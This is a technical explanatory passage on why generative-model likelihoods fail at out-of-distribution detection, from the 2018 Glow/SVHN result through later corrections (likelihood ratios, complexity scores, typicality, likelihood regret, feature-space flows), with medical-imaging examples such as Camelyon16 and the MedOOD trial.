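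Determinants of large matrices take a lot of computation, so flows use layers whose determinants are easy to calculate. An affine coupling layer splits its input into two halves, a and b. It leaves b unchanged and replaces a with a × exp(s(b)) + t(b), where s and t are ordinary neural networks. To undo the step, the program subtracts t(b) and divides by exp(s(b)). The log determinant is the sum of the numbers in s(b). Other layers shuffle or mix the numbers between coupling steps, so all of them eventually change.

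Training adjusts f to raise the average log p(x) of the training images. To generate a new image, the developer draws a z from p_z and runs the network backwards.

### House numbers more likely than the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the low-density rule on Glow, a flow model that Kingma and Dhariwal had published that year. They trained one reduced version on CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on FashionMNIST, 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. They then used the CIFAR-10 model to score house numbers from SVHN and the FashionMNIST model to score handwritten digits from MNIST, in each case with images the same size as the training images.

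The scores are in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of pixel values in the image. A lower score means a more likely image.

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Foreign images (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| The same value at every pixel | 0.589 | 0.339 |
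| Random pixel values | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Both models gave the foreign images higher likelihoods than their own training images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test images is about 3,300 bits per image. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, the gap is about 880 bits. Histograms showed the whole set of foreign scores shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers did not cause the gap. An image with the same value at every pixel received the highest likelihood of all.

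A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrities' faces, also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CelebA images. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs, assigned much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal, on both pairs in the table, with VAEs and with PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from those before it. They left out GANs because there was no settled way to compute a GAN's likelihood.

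Likelihood ranked the images correctly when the datasets were swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers, and one trained on MNIST gave lower likelihoods to images of clothing than to handwritten digits. A detector can therefore pass a test in one direction and fail badly in the other. It can also fail on just one of several foreign datasets. In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), the likelihood of a VAE trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 0.998 against SVHN and 1.000 against CIFAR-10, but only 0.165 against MNIST.

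The SVHN gap may be larger than a random sample of house numbers would have given, because Nalisnick and colleagues scored the official test images. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that these images are simpler on the whole than the training images. A diffusion model and a VAE trained on SVHN assigned higher likelihoods to the test images than to the training images. This difference between the SVHN test and training images can't account for the result on MNIST.

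### Data variance and model curvature

To look for a cause, Nalisnick and colleagues split log p(x) into its two terms. The latent vectors of the house numbers had slightly lower density than those of the photographs, as one would hope, but the volume term was enough higher for the house numbers to outweigh this difference. The team then trained a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers add t(b) without rescaling, so the volume term is the same for every image, and the house numbers were still more likely under this model.

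For this restricted model they could work out why. Let p\* be the distribution of the training images and q that of the foreign images, and suppose that both have the same mean. Expanding log p around that mean to second order gives

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p\*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{H(Σ_q − Σ_p\*)}

where the Σ's are covariance matrices, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H holds the second derivatives of log p, which describe its curvature. Near a peak, log p curves downwards, so H is negative. If the foreign images vary less than the training images, the difference in brackets is negative too, and the product is positive, which means a higher average likelihood for the foreign images.

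A standard normal distribution over 3,072 values shows the size of the effect. Suppose the model fits its training data perfectly, and the foreign data have the same mean but half the variance. Then H contributes −1 per value and the variance difference is −0.5, so the foreign data gain 0.25 nats per value, or 768 nats per image. (A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits.)

For the constant-volume Glow, the expression becomes

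(1/2σ²)(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²)

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance, summed over pixel positions, exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel. The α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the latent density. Squares cannot be negative, so the approximation predicts the failure for almost any weights. This is consistent with results from ordinary Glow models, where SVHN's likelihoods were higher throughout training and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models hardly changed the gap.

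Nalisnick and colleagues summarise the result by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. When they tested this idea by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces variance, the likelihood of both datasets rose. If flows trained on radiographs behave the same way, a rule that rejects low-likelihood images would accept washed-out or nearly blank radiographs, even though these are irregular inputs.

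The analysis relies on an approximation that its developers call crude. It assumes equal means, holds only near the point of expansion, and does not cover the standard Glow, the VAE or the PixelCNN, all of which failed.

### High density and the typical set

A model can give images of house numbers such high densities and still never generate one, because the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume. In many dimensions, these volumes differ enormously.

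A standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions has one dimension for each pixel of a 64 × 64 grey image. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is the sum of 4,096 squared standard normal numbers, which has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 91, so nearly every sample lies close to radius √4,096 = 64. The log density at radius r is a constant minus r²/2, so it is about 2,048 nats higher at the centre, where every value is zero, than at a typical sample. Across samples, the log density has a standard deviation of only about 45 nats.

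Samples nevertheless stay away from the centre, because the region around it has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows in proportion to r⁴⁰⁹⁵, while the density falls as exp(−r²/2), so the probability that a sample lands in the shell peaks sharply at a radius of about 64. An all-zero image would get the best possible score under the low-density rule, even though the model would practically never produce anything like it.

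The region where samples do fall is the typical set. Information theory defines it for a sequence of n independent draws x₁ to xₙ as the sequences that satisfy

H − ε ≤ −(1/n) Σ log p(xⱼ) ≤ H + ε

where H is the entropy, the average of −log p over the distribution, and ε is a small tolerance. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the entropy is 0.971 bits per toss. The most probable single sequence is all heads, at 0.737 bits per toss, but it is not typical. Nearly all long sequences have about 60% heads.

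In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) suggest that this mismatch may explain the 2018 failure. In their view, a likelihood test can fail even when the model is not badly calibrated. A typicality test, one of the later corrections, flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

### Low-level statistics

Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that their models captured low-level statistics, such as the smoothness of neighbouring pixels, more than what the pictures showed. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko et al., 2020) supported this for flows, finding that they learned correlations between nearby pixels and general-purpose ways of turning images into latent vectors. Little of this was specific to the training collection. The team could also push a flow towards learning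 the content of the images by changing its coupling layers, which is stronger evidence than a correlation because it altered the suspected cause.

This explanation fits both the scores of uniform images, whose neighbouring pixels are perfectly predictable, and the asymmetry between smooth house numbers and detailed photographs. Likelihood ratios, another later correction, are meant to cancel the part of the score that comes from such statistics.

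### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the failures to errors in the fitted density. They think the CIFAR-10 and SVHN distributions do not overlap, because the process that produced CIFAR-10 would never produce an SVHN house number, even with infinitely many samples. If so, the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at every house number, and a model that assigns high density there is wrong. A perfect model would separate the two collections with an AUROC of 100%.

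The typical-set explanation, by contrast, requires images of house numbers to lie inside the range of CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues show that this has awkward consequences. If the distributions overlap, no detector can separate them without error, even one built with exact knowledge of the training distribution. The best possible score for detecting a foreign distribution q is also the ratio p(x)/q(x), where p is the training distribution, so a model that wrongly learned a density proportional to that ratio would detect q better than a model that learned p exactly.

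They also prove that no detector based on a single score works against every foreign distribution. Suppose the training distribution consists of ten equally probable images, and a foreign source always produces the same one of the ten. A perfect model gives that image the same likelihood as the others, so the AUROC is 50%. Developers therefore have to specify which kinds of OOD image they want to detect.

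The case for separate distributions is persuasive for house numbers and animals but weaker for many medical shifts. A second hospital's radiograph may be one that the first hospital could have taken, and tissue with very early disease can look healthy. When distributions overlap like this, even a perfect density can rank images in the wrong order, as in the example with half the variance.

Estimation error could come from chance in the training run. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that many different models fit the training data about equally well, so the likelihood from a single one is unreliable on unfamiliar images. Averaging over several models should help if that were the whole problem, but the models apparently share the error. Averaging did not help Nalisnick and colleagues, and it did not help with Raya's VAEs, where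 the likelihood AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.119 for both one VAE and the average of ten.

However, the choice of model can matter a great deal. Raya's VAE for FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 0.60 against MNIST when its decoder treated each pixel as the probability of a white dot, and 0.99 when its decoder used a normal distribution for each pixel. The true distribution of clothing pictures was the same both times, so the weak result on that pair came from the model rather than from an inherent limit of density.

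### Density and the choice of coordinates

Some researchers doubt that density itself is a reliable basis for detecting unusual data. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) recounts Le Lan and Dinh's (2021) argument that likelihood rankings depend on how the data are represented.

The change-of-variables formula shows why. Let x be the brightness of a single pixel, between 0 and 1, with density 2x, so that bright values are denser than dark ones. If a developer stores u = x² instead, the density of u is 1 everywhere, and bright and dark values are equally dense. With u = x³ the ranking reverses and dark values are denser, even though all three densities are exact models of the same pixel.

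Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) attribute this finding to entropy. The average log-likelihood of foreign images under a model p is −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p), where q is the distribution of the foreign images, H(q) is its entropy, and KL is the divergence also used in the VAE's training objective. A simple collection of images has low entropy, so its average log-likelihood can be high despite a large divergence from the model.

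If Zhang and colleagues are right that the collections don't overlap, neither argument justifies the 2018 models' rankings. A perfect model would then give the foreign images a density of zero in any coordinates, and the divergence would be infinite. Both arguments are more relevant to foreign images that the training distribution could produce, but only rarely.

### The geometric account of 2024

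Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can rank images of house numbers as more normal than its training images and still fit the training data well. Images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which it can vary and remain plausible. A point on a circle drawn in a plane, for example, has a local intrinsic dimension of 1. Simple images have few such directions, so the volume around them is tiny, and a model can give them very high density but almost no probability.

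Their illustration is a model in three dimensions with two clusters. The in-distribution cluster has weight 1 − δ and is shaped like a sheet, with spread σ in two directions and a much smaller spread ε in the third. The foreign cluster has weight δ and is shaped like a needle, with spread σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The density at a cluster's centre is proportional to its weight divided by the product of its three spreads, so

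density at foreign centre / density at in-distribution centre = δσ / ((1 − δ)ε)

If σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the density at the foreign centre is about 100 times the density at the in-distribution centre, yet only one generated sample in a million comes from the foreign cluster. Assigning a millionth of the probability to that cluster lowers the log-likelihood of ordinary test data by about a millionth of a nat, too little for any evaluation to detect.

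Kamkari and colleagues say they largely agree with Zhang and colleagues, who had offered a similar explanation based on probability mass, but they dispute that poor fit causes the failure. As evidence, they show that a flow trained on FashionMNIST assigns lower likelihoods to its own samples than to MNIST digits. The samples come from the model's own distribution, so a general mismatch with the training data cannot be the reason. But Zhang and colleagues had already argued that even a minimal error is enough to cause the failure. The needle is such an error, so the two accounts are close on this point too.

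If the geometric account is right, foreign images should have a lower local intrinsic dimension than the training images where likelihood fails. To test this, Kamkari and colleagues built a detector that flags an image if its likelihood or estimated dimension is low. For a flow, the estimated dimension is the number of latent directions along which a small step noticeably changes the image. They also tested diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. The table gives AUROCs.

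| Trained on | Foreign images | Flow, likelihood | Flow, with dimension | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, with dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |

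The prediction holds well for SVHN and MNIST. The improvement is modest when the foreign images are faces, so dimension is only a partial explanation. The combined figures are somewhat inflated because a detector with two thresholds has many possible settings for each false-alarm rate, and the AUROC here uses the best of them. A hospital could not identify that setting without OOD images. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that their dimension estimates for diffusion models differ greatly from those of established methods. They suspect that the detector works because it depends only on how the estimates rank.

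Geometry explains how a region can have high density but negligible probability, but not why images of house numbers fall in one. Kamkari and colleagues attribute this to low-level image statistics. A network that assigns higher density when neighbouring pixels are predictable will do so for any smooth image, including kinds absent from its training data. Together, the two explanations account for most of the evidence from 2018.

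### Tumour tissue scored as more normal than healthy tissue

Raya's thesis shows the same failure in medical images. He trained VAEs on 32 × 32 pixel patches of healthy lymph-node tissue from Camelyon16, a public collection of pathology slides, and treated patches with metastatic breast cancer as OOD. In one version of the test, he selected the regions by hand so that every tumour patch consisted entirely of tumour. This version used 200,000 healthy patches for training and 20,000 patches of each kind for testing. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.147, which means that in about 85% of pairs of one tumour patch and one healthy patch, the VAE gave the tumour patch the higher likelihood.

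Averaging over several sets of weights did not fix the ranking. A Bayesian VAE reached 0.152, and an ensemble of ten VAEs reached 0.293. On the same patches, a method similar to a typicality test, which flags unusual combinations of several model statistics, reached 0.84. The likelihoods therefore did contain information about the tissue, but the low-density rule ranked the patches in the wrong direction.

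In a second version, called PCam32, a patch counted as tumour if even one of its pixels was tumour. The likelihood AUROC was 0.452, slightly worse than chance, and the method that had reached 0.84 fell to 0.39. Many of these tumour patches are mostly healthy tissue, so here the two distributions probably do overlap, and no score could separate them fully. The same healthy-tissue model did little better on an easy task, with an AUROC of 0.576 when the foreign images were CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

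Raya suggests that the typical set and the region of highest density do not coincide in these models, though an AUROC alone is not enough to tell this apart from a fault in the fitted density. The experiments also used small patches and a semantic shift, so they do not show how often likelihood would be misleading for whole scans or for slides from a new scanner.

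## Corrections to the likelihood score, 2019 to 2026

When a model gives tumour patches a higher likelihood than healthy ones, its likelihoods still reflect a difference between them. From 2019, several groups therefore kept the trained generative models and changed how they converted likelihoods into OOD scores. They developed most of these corrections on small photographs, and there is less evidence from medical scans.

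### The ratio to a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, first studied how a program that identifies bacteria from 250-letter pieces of DNA could detect pieces from unknown kinds. A generative model trained on known bacteria did this poorly because its likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria. In images of clothing and digits, the share of black pixels had a similar effect, and its correlation with the likelihood was 0.85.

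Ren and colleagues treat an input as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which carries the content. If the two are independent, p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). They then train a second model, p₀, on damaged copies of the training data. To make the copies, the program replaces each pixel value or letter, with a small probability μ, by a random other value. This destroys much of the content but leaves the background statistics. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

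LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

and a low value counts as OOD. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels and only the content affects the score.

Suppose a training image gets −500 nats from its background and −800 from its object, while a foreign image gets −300 and −700. The foreign image then has the higher log-likelihood, −1,000 against −1,300. The background model gives the two backgrounds the same values as before, but it gives the training object −1,000, because its training data contained such objects only in damaged form, and the foreign object −720. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore 200 for the training image and 20 for the foreign one, so the training image now scores higher, as it should.

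With PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The gain on DNA was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755, and bacteria genetically close to the training classes tended to be harder to detect. The team chose μ using other OOD data, such as greyscale copies of CIFAR-10. They found that simulated OOD data could also be used for this, which matters to a hospital with no collection of irregular scans.

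A new scanner mostly changes noise, sharpness and contrast, the kind of low-level statistics the likelihood ratio is meant to cancel. If these changes affect both models' likelihoods in the same way, the ratio will hardly change and the detector will miss the shift.

### The compressed file size

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) replaced the background model with an ordinary image compressor. To test whether simplicity alone raises the likelihood, they averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks and scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood rose with each increase in block size, although the images never resembled photographs. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed file size was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10.

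Their score subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high S marks an image as OOD. A compressor that stores an image in n bits implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^-n, so S is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as a general-purpose background model. The trained model should assign higher probabilities than the compressor to images like its training data, but not to other images. This method doesn't require training a second network, but all images must have the same bit depth before compression.

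The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, using the FLIF compressor. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain photographs of other objects in a similar style.

| Images scored | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
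| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction fixes the score when the foreign images are simpler than the training images. It helps much less on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose images are about as complex as CIFAR-10's, and it made PixelCNN++ worse on TinyImageNet. The bottom row should be 0.5, since those images come from the training distribution. Serrà and colleagues compared foreign images with the images the model had trained on, so part of Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100 probably reflects that the model had not seen the images before, rather than that they were out of distribution. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applied a complexity correction to diffusion models.

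### The typicality test

The typicality test flags likelihoods on either side of the usual range. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed it a year after reporting the original failure. Serrà and colleagues objected that it needed batches of inputs of the same type, whereas a hospital also has to judge single scans. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, give the single-image form:

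T(x) = |−log p(x) − Ĥ|

Here Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images, which estimates the entropy. In the earlier example of a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, the log density of the all-zero image is about 45 standard deviations above the average, so this test flags it.

The test fails when foreign images have likelihoods close to the training average, and it can even do worse than chance. Suppose the log-likelihoods of normal and foreign images follow Gaussian distributions with the same mean, but the foreign ones have half the standard deviation. The foreign images then lie closer to Ĥ on average, so they appear more typical than the normal ones. The AUROC is (2/π) arctan(0.5), or about 0.30.

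### One scan under three scores

Suppose a detector for frontal chest radiographs receives a knee radiograph by mistake. On normal chest images, the negative log-likelihood averages 3.0 bits per pixel, with 95% of images below 3.3 and 95% within 0.4 of the average. The compressed files average 3.6 bits per pixel, so the complexity score S averages −0.6, and 95% of chest images have an S below −0.4. The detector uses these three 95% limits as its thresholds.

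Much of the knee image is black, so the model predicts it easily, at 2.2 bits per pixel, and it compresses to 2.4. Plain likelihood accepts the image because 2.2 is below the threshold of 3.3. The complexity score is 2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2, which is above its threshold of −0.4, so that detector flags the image. The typicality test also flags it because its score, |2.2 − 3.0| = 0.8, is above the threshold of 0.4.

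The two corrections give different results for the other two images below. One is the same knee image after a technician has cropped it so that the knee fills the frame. The other is a valid chest radiograph with unusually wide black borders.

| Image | −log₂ p(x) | File size | Likelihood | Complexity | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee in a mostly black frame | 2.2 | 2.4 | accept | flag (−0.2) | flag (0.8) |
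| Knee filling the frame | 2.9 | 3.1 | accept | flag (−0.2) | accept (0.1) |
| Chest with wide borders | 2.2 | 2.8 | accept | accept (−0.6) | flag (0.8) |

Typicality misses the cropped knee and wrongly flags the chest. The complexity correction classifies all three images correctly because the model needs only 0.2 bits fewer than the compressor for a knee, compared with 0.6 for a chest. If the model had mainly learned how X-ray images look in general, it might need 0.6 bits fewer for both, and the complexity correction would then accept the knee too.

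### The 2026 retest

Bomatter and colleagues compared these scores on continuous normalizing flows, which gradually transform an image into its latent vector by solving a differential equation. They used PNG files for the complexity correction. The last column gives the AUROC of their own method, Signal in the Noise.

| Trained on | Foreign images | Likelihood | Complexity | Typicality | Signal in the Noise |
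|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

For the model trained on faces, the complexity correction made both results worse, and its AUROC of 0.077 against SVHN is among the worst in the comparison. Serrà and colleagues did not report results for models trained on faces or house numbers. They also found that better compressors gave slightly better scores, so using PNG may explain a little of the failure. Typicality did worse than chance on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where the two sets of likelihoods overlap. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the images it ranked as most OOD were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain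 backgrounds.

The team also tried the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises disagreement between models. It takes the average log-likelihood over five separately trained models and subtracts the variance. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was only 0.332, because the models disagreed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones.

Signal in the Noise tests the latent vector z instead of the likelihood. If the flow has learned its training distribution well, a normal image should become a list of independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the numbers in z depart from a Gaussian distribution. To find patterns between the numbers, the method computes their power spectrum (the strength of each frequency) and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is about 1 for pure noise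 and higher when some frequencies dominate. The method converts each statistic to its rank among normal validation images and uses the higher rank as the score. It needs no OOD images, and Bomatter and colleagues prove that it keeps the false-alarm rate at a chosen level as long as incoming normal images resemble the validation images.

The flow that Bomatter and colleagues tested failed to turn large patches of constant colour into proper noise, even in familiar photographs, so some normal images received very high scores. The same weakness could affect radiographs and brain scans, many of which have wide black margins, but the researchers tested the method only on photographs.

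### Likelihood regret and the β-VAE

Zhisheng Xiao, Qing Yan and Yali Amit proposed likelihood regret for VAEs in 2020. As Bomatter and colleagues describe it, the program takes the trained model, continues training it for a few steps on the test image alone, and measures how much the likelihood of that image improves:

R(x) = log p(x; θₓ) − log p(x; θ)

θ denotes the original weights and θₓ the weights after the extra steps. A large improvement means that the original model fitted the image badly, so an image with a high R is classed as OOD. A simple image may have a high likelihood both before and after the extra steps, and subtracting one from the other removes that advantage. If an ordinary scan rises from −5,000 to −4,980 nats, its regret R is 20. A foreign scan that rises from −3,000 to −2,850 nats has a regret of 150, so it is rated more unusual even though its likelihood is higher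 both before and after.

For a VAE, the program has to use the ELBO in place of the exact likelihood. If retraining changes only the encoder, the likelihood under the decoder stays the same. The regret then measures how much closer the ELBO has moved to that likelihood, which is how badly the original encoder summarised the image. A foreign image that the encoder already summarises well has almost no regret, so the detector accepts it. The retraining must be repeated for every scan, which makes the method slower than a single pass through the model.

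Simon and Briassouli (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation with β-VAE and Likelihood Regret*, applied likelihood regret to three-dimensional medical scans. They combined a U-Net, which outlines structures, with a β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term of the ELBO by a factor β to encourage each latent number to represent a separate property of the image. They then computed one regret score for the image and another for the segmentation mask, which is the outline. An image can be normal while the annotator's mask is corrupted or wrong, a case they say earlier research had not addressed. They report excellent results for large shifts and competitive results for very small ones. The mask score seems most useful for checking training data, since a new scan has no annotator's mask.

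### Noise, blur and the likelihood gradient

The collections in the 2026 table differ in content. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, addressed covariate shift instead. Their main experiments used photographs rather than medical scans. They trained models on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet200, then tested whether the scores could detect copies with added noise, blur, altered contrast and other artificial damage at five levels of severity.

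Viviers and colleagues found that flows scored by likelihood were extremely sensitive to noise but assigned high likelihood to blurred or recoloured images. An alternative score, the length of the gradient ‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖, measures how quickly the log density changes as the pixels change. It responded to blur and colour changes but missed noise. They call this gradient score typicality, although it differs from the distance to the average likelihood that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed.

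Their Normalized Score Distance adds the two, after expressing each as a number of standard deviations from its training average:

NSD(x) = |log p(x) − μ_L| / σ_L + |‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖ − μ_T| / σ_T

The μ's and σ's are the means and standard deviations over the training images. The absolute values make the score sensitive to deviations in either direction.

They also built CovariateFlow, a flow that concentrates on fine detail. A mild Gaussian blur splits each image into a smooth version x_L and the remaining detail x_H = x − x_L. The flow learns log p(x_H | x_L), the log-density of the detail given the smooth version, so it does not have to learn what the pictures show. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, averaged over all types and levels of damage.

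| Model and score | CIFAR-10, damaged | ImageNet200, damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 57.7 | 36.2 |
| Glow, gradient | 41.6 | 51.0 |
| Glow, NSD | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| CovariateFlow, likelihood | 58.3 | 25.5 |
| CovariateFlow, gradient | 45.5 | 61.8 |
| CovariateFlow, NSD | 74.9 | 72.3 |

The combined score beat both of its parts for every model on every dataset. With CovariateFlow, its FPR95 still averaged about 60%, which is too high for routine use, although that average includes very slightly damaged images. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC rose from 65.9% at the lowest severity to 81.7% at the highest. Viviers and colleagues recommend plain likelihood only when a developer expects noise and no other kind of damage. Computing the gradient requires an extra backward pass through the network for each image, which adds to the time and memory needed.

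A workshop paper by Abdi, Valiuddin and three colleagues, cited in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), states its conclusion in its title, *Typicality excels likelihood for unsupervised out-of-distribution detection in medical imaging*. All five also co-wrote the study by Viviers and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The title's claim may also not hold as a general rule, because in the table above the gradient score that Viviers and colleagues call typicality did worse than likelihood on CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNet200.

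### From pixels to features

All the scores so far start from a model of the pixels. Another approach passes the scan through an already trained network and models the density of its features, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. The score is −log p(φ(x)), where φ(x) denotes the features of scan x. The features of a network trained to recognise disease should represent anatomy and pathology better than raw pixels do, and there are far fewer of them to model.

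The density model can be as simple as a Gaussian, as in the Mahalanobis distance, a common detector that measures how far a scan's features lie from the centre of a Gaussian fitted to the training features. This is harder with segmentation networks because their features are about ten times as large as a classifier's, according to *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which compresses the features before measuring the distance. The paper also tests the distance to the nearest training scans, which does not assume the features are Gaussian.

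A flow is more flexible than a Gaussian. A diffusion model can also learn the distribution of features, and solving a differential equation then gives their likelihood. If the encoder is trained without labels, this approach needs no diagnoses, which helps with collections such as pathology slides, where expert labels are scarce.

### The MedOOD trial

Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, trained a flow on the features of a frozen classifier. The method is post-hoc, so a hospital could add it to an approved model without changing the model's weights. The classifier was a ResNet18, which processes a scan in five stages. They averaged each stage's output over the image, joined the five resulting vectors into one, scaled it to length 1 and passed it to a flow with four coupling layers.

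The MedOOD test collection is built around a classifier that separates glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from lower-grade gliomas. The normal test scans were 155 T1-weighted MRI scans of adults with glioma, 75 from the multi-centre BraTS 2020 collection and 80 from a hospital in Bern. The 21 sets of out-of-distribution (OOD) scans included simulated artefacts and other patient groups, scan types, diagnoses and organs.

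The flow reached an AUROC of 84.61% (95% confidence interval 82.12% to 87.16%). The strongest of the ten published detectors in the comparison were the Mahalanobis distance, at 80.87%, and ViM, which combines a classifier's features with its logits, at 80.65%. The flow's lead over each was statistically significant in paired tests. Its FPR95 was 67.74%. The paper counts OOD scans as positives, so a threshold that catches 95% of them also flags about two-thirds of the normal scans.

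| Type of shift | Average AUROC | Hardest set | AUROC on that set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other organs | 100% | abdomen and lower spine, equal | 100% |
| Other types of scan | 94.4% | FLAIR, another MRI setting | 87.8% |
| Simulated artefacts | 91.0% | reduced resolution | 61.6% |
| Other patient groups | 70.3% | patients in Sub-Saharan Africa | 60.1% |
| Other diagnoses | 68.4% | stroke | 59.0% |

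The headline figure pools all the OOD scans, so it depends on how many of each kind the collection contains. Nearly half have simulated artefacts or show other organs, and the flow did best on these. The average over the remaining scans, weighted by set size, is about 77%. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that subtle differences between populations remain a problem.

Two design choices affect how the results should be interpreted. The classifier and flow were not trained on scans from Bern, but the trial counted those scans as normal because they showed the same disease on the same type of MRI. A detector therefore scored better if it ignored this change of hospital, which by a strict definition is itself a dataset shift. The team also chose the final flow by how well it separated T1-weighted from T2-weighted scans. They used no OOD scans to fit the flow's weights, but this selection may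 have favoured versions that detect other types of MRI well.

On MedMNIST, a benchmark of medical images shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels, the flow did better, with an AUROC of 93.80% against 88.08% for ViM. The normal images were abdominal CT slices taken across the body. AUROC was 100% for pathology slides, skin photographs, retinal images and blood cells, which look nothing like CT. It was 78.19% for front-to-back views of the same abdominal organs, which look much more like the normal images.

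### Shifts the features leave out

A feature-based score can detect only changes that affect the features. Let p and q be the distributions of normal and shifted scans, and let p_φ and q_φ be the distributions of their features. Whatever the network φ does,

KL(q_φ ‖ p_φ) ≤ KL(q ‖ p)

so passing scans through a network can never increase this measure of the difference between the two distributions. If the network maps shifted and normal scans to features with the same distribution, the left side is zero. The AUROC is then 50%, even with a perfect density model.

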